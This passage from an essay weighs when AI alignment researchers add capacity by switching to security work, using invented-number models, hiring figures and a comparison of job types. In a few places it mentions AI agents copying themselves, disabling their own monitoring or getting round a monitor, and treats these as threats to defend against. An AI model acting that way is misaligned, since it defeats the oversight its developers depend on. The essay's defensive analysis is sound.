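However, the AI safety community includes security professionals who worry about AI, and they are the people Chaver most wants to recruit. She also left out work that relies heavily on machine-learning research, which alignment researchers do best. And frontier companies have started to pay for some of the work she describes. OpenAI, for example, has advertised for a security researcher to prepare defences against its own AI agents. Her argument is still the best one for switching, but it applies to few problems and may not apply to them for long.

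### The case that switchers duplicate other hires

The opposing argument starts from the fact that frontier companies have plenty of money and good commercial reasons to protect their models, and are already hiring. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article on Silicon Valley's rush to hire insider-threat experts, reports that similar recruitment at OpenAI rose from 9 to 22 in a year. Both sets of figures cover one small part of security, but Anthropic is also recruiting more widely. The Stack reports that it hired Netflix's former security chief and was looking for specialists in incident response, virtual machines and cloud security.

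Some of these posts are hard to fill even at very high pay. OpenAI and Anthropic still couldn't find enough people, according to a former US Secret Service agent cited by Huxiu. But the shortage doesn't help alignment researchers much. OpenAI's senior investigator post requires at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance. In early 2024, the company asked for only three years' experience for a more junior version of the job.

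Governments also train security specialists without recruiting from alignment research. The US military spends one to three years training each of its network attackers, and some later leave for companies. Ladish thinks governments have the best attackers and technology companies have the best defenders. Zabel and Muehlhauser mention government bodies and large security companies that train graduates with a technical background, so a young engineer can enter security without first spending years on alignment.

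Experienced outsiders are also likely to do the work better. 80,000 Hours thinks a specialist in infrastructure, hardware or verification is closer to being qualified than almost anyone who starts from scratch, even if the specialist knows little about AI. If so, R is larger than S, and hiring the convert reduces capacity whenever the specialist was available.

All this makes a strong case against moving alignment researchers into ordinary infrastructure, detection and corporate security jobs. The case is much weaker against moving them into research that no company has decided to pay for. The number of counterintelligence staff at Anthropic isn't evidence of whether anyone would otherwise have studied how to stop an AI agent from copying itself.

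### Whether companies spend too little

One reply to the duplication argument is that companies have too little incentive to protect their models, because most of the harm from an attack can fall on other people. Sella Nevo's essay for IFP gives the example of a foreign government that plants a backdoor to use in a future war, which doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a protection costs $300 million and reduces the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. The theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The company can expect to save only $200 million, so it doesn't buy the protection, even though everyone together could expect to save $2.2 billion. Competition makes this worse, because a company that buys the protection has $300 million less to spend on better models than rivals that don't.

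Ladish guessed that defending against the most capable states might take about a third of an AI company's budget. He thought ordinary incentives might get companies to SL3, and some perhaps to SL4, but not to SL5. Nearly three years later, the reported assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly consistent with that. Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that experts responded by calling for stronger safeguards, more investment and more government oversight.

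There is also some evidence that people inside the companies saw problems before their managers dealt with them. After OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, several former employees said they weren't surprised. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in 2022. Former employees may remember the warnings that proved right better than the ones that didn't, but it's hard to blame the lapses on a shortage of people who could recognise them.

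Companies sometimes do accept delays for the sake of security. According to the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic delayed training its next model because it had not yet met the standard of security and alignment it had set.

When companies underinvest in security, alignment researchers who switch to it don't necessarily add capacity, because a company that won't pay for a protection won't hire anyone to build it. More applicants could help a little by making security staff cheaper, but most of the $300 million in the example would go on buildings, chips and lost time. The people who would add the most capacity have another source of money, such as a grant or a government salary, or can persuade a company to spend more.

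### Which jobs pass the test

The table gives a rough judgement of how likely an alignment researcher who switches is to add security capacity, before subtracting any loss to alignment. It assumes the researcher is one of the better-suited candidates for that kind of work.

| Job family | Frontier company | Government | Nonprofit, university or startup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corporate security | Very low | Very low | Very low |
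| Infrastructure security | Low, but moderate for training-cluster engineers | Low | Moderate |
| Detection, response and insider threat | Low for human intruders, moderate for AI agents | Low | Moderate for research on AI agents |
| Hardware and cryptography | Low | Low | Moderate for those who already know the subject |
| Penetration testing | Low, but moderate for AI products | Low, but moderate for AI models | Moderate |
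| Security research and development | Moderate | Moderate to high | High |
| Policy and standards | Low to moderate | Moderate | Moderate to high |

Alignment researchers who move into security at frontier companies are most likely to add capacity in jobs where knowledge of models or training clusters makes up for inexperience in security, such as working out whether an AI agent meant to disable its own monitoring. They are unlikely to add capacity in hardware security, even though companies struggle to find specialists. Suppose a company has only a 30 per cent chance of finding a chip-security engineer, who would do 1.7 units of work in two years, while an alignment researcher in the same post would do 0.2. Hiring the researcher would change expected capacity by 0.2 − (0.3 × 1.7), or −0.31 units, so the company would do better to keep looking.

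Government posts pay much less, so they are harder to fill and p is smaller. A nonprofit researcher who would accept a government salary to test AI systems might therefore add more capacity there than in a better-paid job at Anthropic. Citizenship and clearance rules exclude many researchers, and government funding limits the number of posts. The programme Nevo proposes for IFP would create many more, with government money for hardware security research and small prototype data centres, followed by full-scale ones costing tens of billions of dollars. Experienced engineers would get most of those jobs, but the prototypes are also meant for training staff, so some researchers might learn well there.

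Chaver says that policy research organisations outside companies and government, such as RAND, can take on more people. Companies and governments can still adopt ideas from outside. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, promoted the idea of chips that can verify their own location. The idea later appeared in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Nvidia developed it as a feature.

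Most such projects are less successful. 80,000 Hours warns people entering the field that what they build may not get much use. S is then close to zero, even if no one else would have done the work. Grants can cause displacement too. If a funder has money for ten projects and an alignment researcher's proposal takes the place of a cryptographer's, the formula applies to the grant as it would to a job.

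### Recruiting outsiders or asking researchers for advice

Moving an alignment researcher into security is only worthwhile if there isn't a better way to get the same work done. The obvious alternative is to recruit an experienced security professional who wouldn't otherwise have worked on frontier AI. A commenter on Zabel and Muehlhauser's post, who had studied some security and tried to hire a security officer, suggested making people well into security careers more concerned about catastrophic risks. The commenter suspected that it is harder to become good at security through training than to become good at machine learning, but called this claim bold and unsubstantiated.

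An outsider who takes a post can displace another candidate, just as a researcher can. In the infrastructure example, an outsider who does 1.7 units of work adds only 0.17, because the company had a 90 per cent chance of hiring someone equally good anyway. In the research post, an outsider who does 1.6 units adds 1.28. Neither hire takes anything away from alignment work. The outsider's former employer, perhaps a bank, loses an engineer but can look for another among more than five million security workers.

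Recruiting outsiders can be difficult. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on interviews with experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law and policy, called it the most complicated career change they had ever made. They weren't necessarily security specialists, and a cloud engineer who joins a frontier company's security team probably has a much easier time. But someone asked to leave a stable job for a small nonprofit with no other security staff might well refuse, and then retraining a researcher for security work may be the only option.

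Alignment researchers can also advise a security team without leaving their jobs. Suppose a researcher spends half a day a week telling a team of five which experiments a new restriction would break and how an AI agent might get round a monitor. Over two years, this takes about 0.2 units of work away from alignment. If it makes the team 5 per cent more productive, it adds 0.5 units of security work. The researcher doesn't fill a post that someone else would have taken, so nothing has to be subtracted for displacement.

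| Option (invented numbers, over two years) | Additional security capacity | Alignment work lost | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher takes the infrastructure post | −0.43 | 0.74 | −1.17 |
| Researcher takes the research post | 1.08 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Experienced outsider takes the research post | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Researcher advises a team for half a day a week | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

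Advising comes out nearly as well as full conversion to a research post and is far less risky. A researcher whose advice turns out to be useless can stop after a month, rather than losing a year to retraining. But a second adviser would probably add less than the first, and advisers can't take over the work of building the monitor and responding when it raises an alarm at three in the morning. An adviser who learns where the defences are weak is also one more person who could leak that information, so it makes sense to choose researchers who already have access to the systems.

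Researchers can probably help most with infrastructure security by advising, because they have useful knowledge but would take years to become good engineers. Half a day a week won't be enough for a research project that needs someone's full attention.

### What alignment research would lose

The examples assume that alignment loses 0.74 units over two years, but the real figure depends heavily on who leaves. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety in late 2025. Many talented junior researchers were entering the field, but organisations couldn't take them all on because they had too few senior people to supervise them. Even organisations with enough money had this problem, since a senior researcher can mentor only a few people well. These are impressions from interviews, and MATS trains junior researchers, so it has an interest in how employers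 see them. But it has little to gain from saying that the field can't absorb them all.

Suppose a junior researcher who leaves alignment would have done 1 unit of alignment work in two years. If there is a 95 per cent chance that an equally good applicant replaces them, alignment loses only 0.05 units on average. MATS Research found that some larger organisations couldn't grow because of limits on headcount. When a junior researcher leaves one of those organisations, it can hire someone it would otherwise have turned away.

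A senior researcher who supervises four juniors is much harder to replace. Suppose this person does 2 units of their own work, and each junior does 1 unit with good supervision but only 0.4 without it. If the senior researcher leaves and nobody takes over, alignment research loses 2 + (4 × 0.6), or 4.4 units. A security job would make up for that only if a year of security work were worth several years of alignment work.

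The researchers alignment can most easily spare are often the least useful to security. 80,000 Hours says that AI security also has far more junior than senior people, so a junior researcher who switched would still be waiting for supervision. Senior researchers can plan their own projects and would need less help, but alignment would lose the most if they left. The best candidates are probably in between, such as an engineer who runs experiments well but doesn't mentor anyone, or a researcher whose project is ending and who already knows some cryptography.

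AI may make the loss of a junior researcher matter even less, and make senior researchers even harder to replace. The organisations that spoke to MATS Research expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for routine technical work and more people with good judgement about what to study.

Some people could move into security without reducing the amount of alignment research. They include junior applicants whom alignment organisations turned down only because the organisations lacked supervisors, and engineers who work on making models more capable. Anthropic has begun moving some of these engineers into safety and security work. Many such engineers know the training clusters at least as well as anyone on an alignment team, so a frontier company that wants to retrain its own staff for infrastructure security should probably ask them first.
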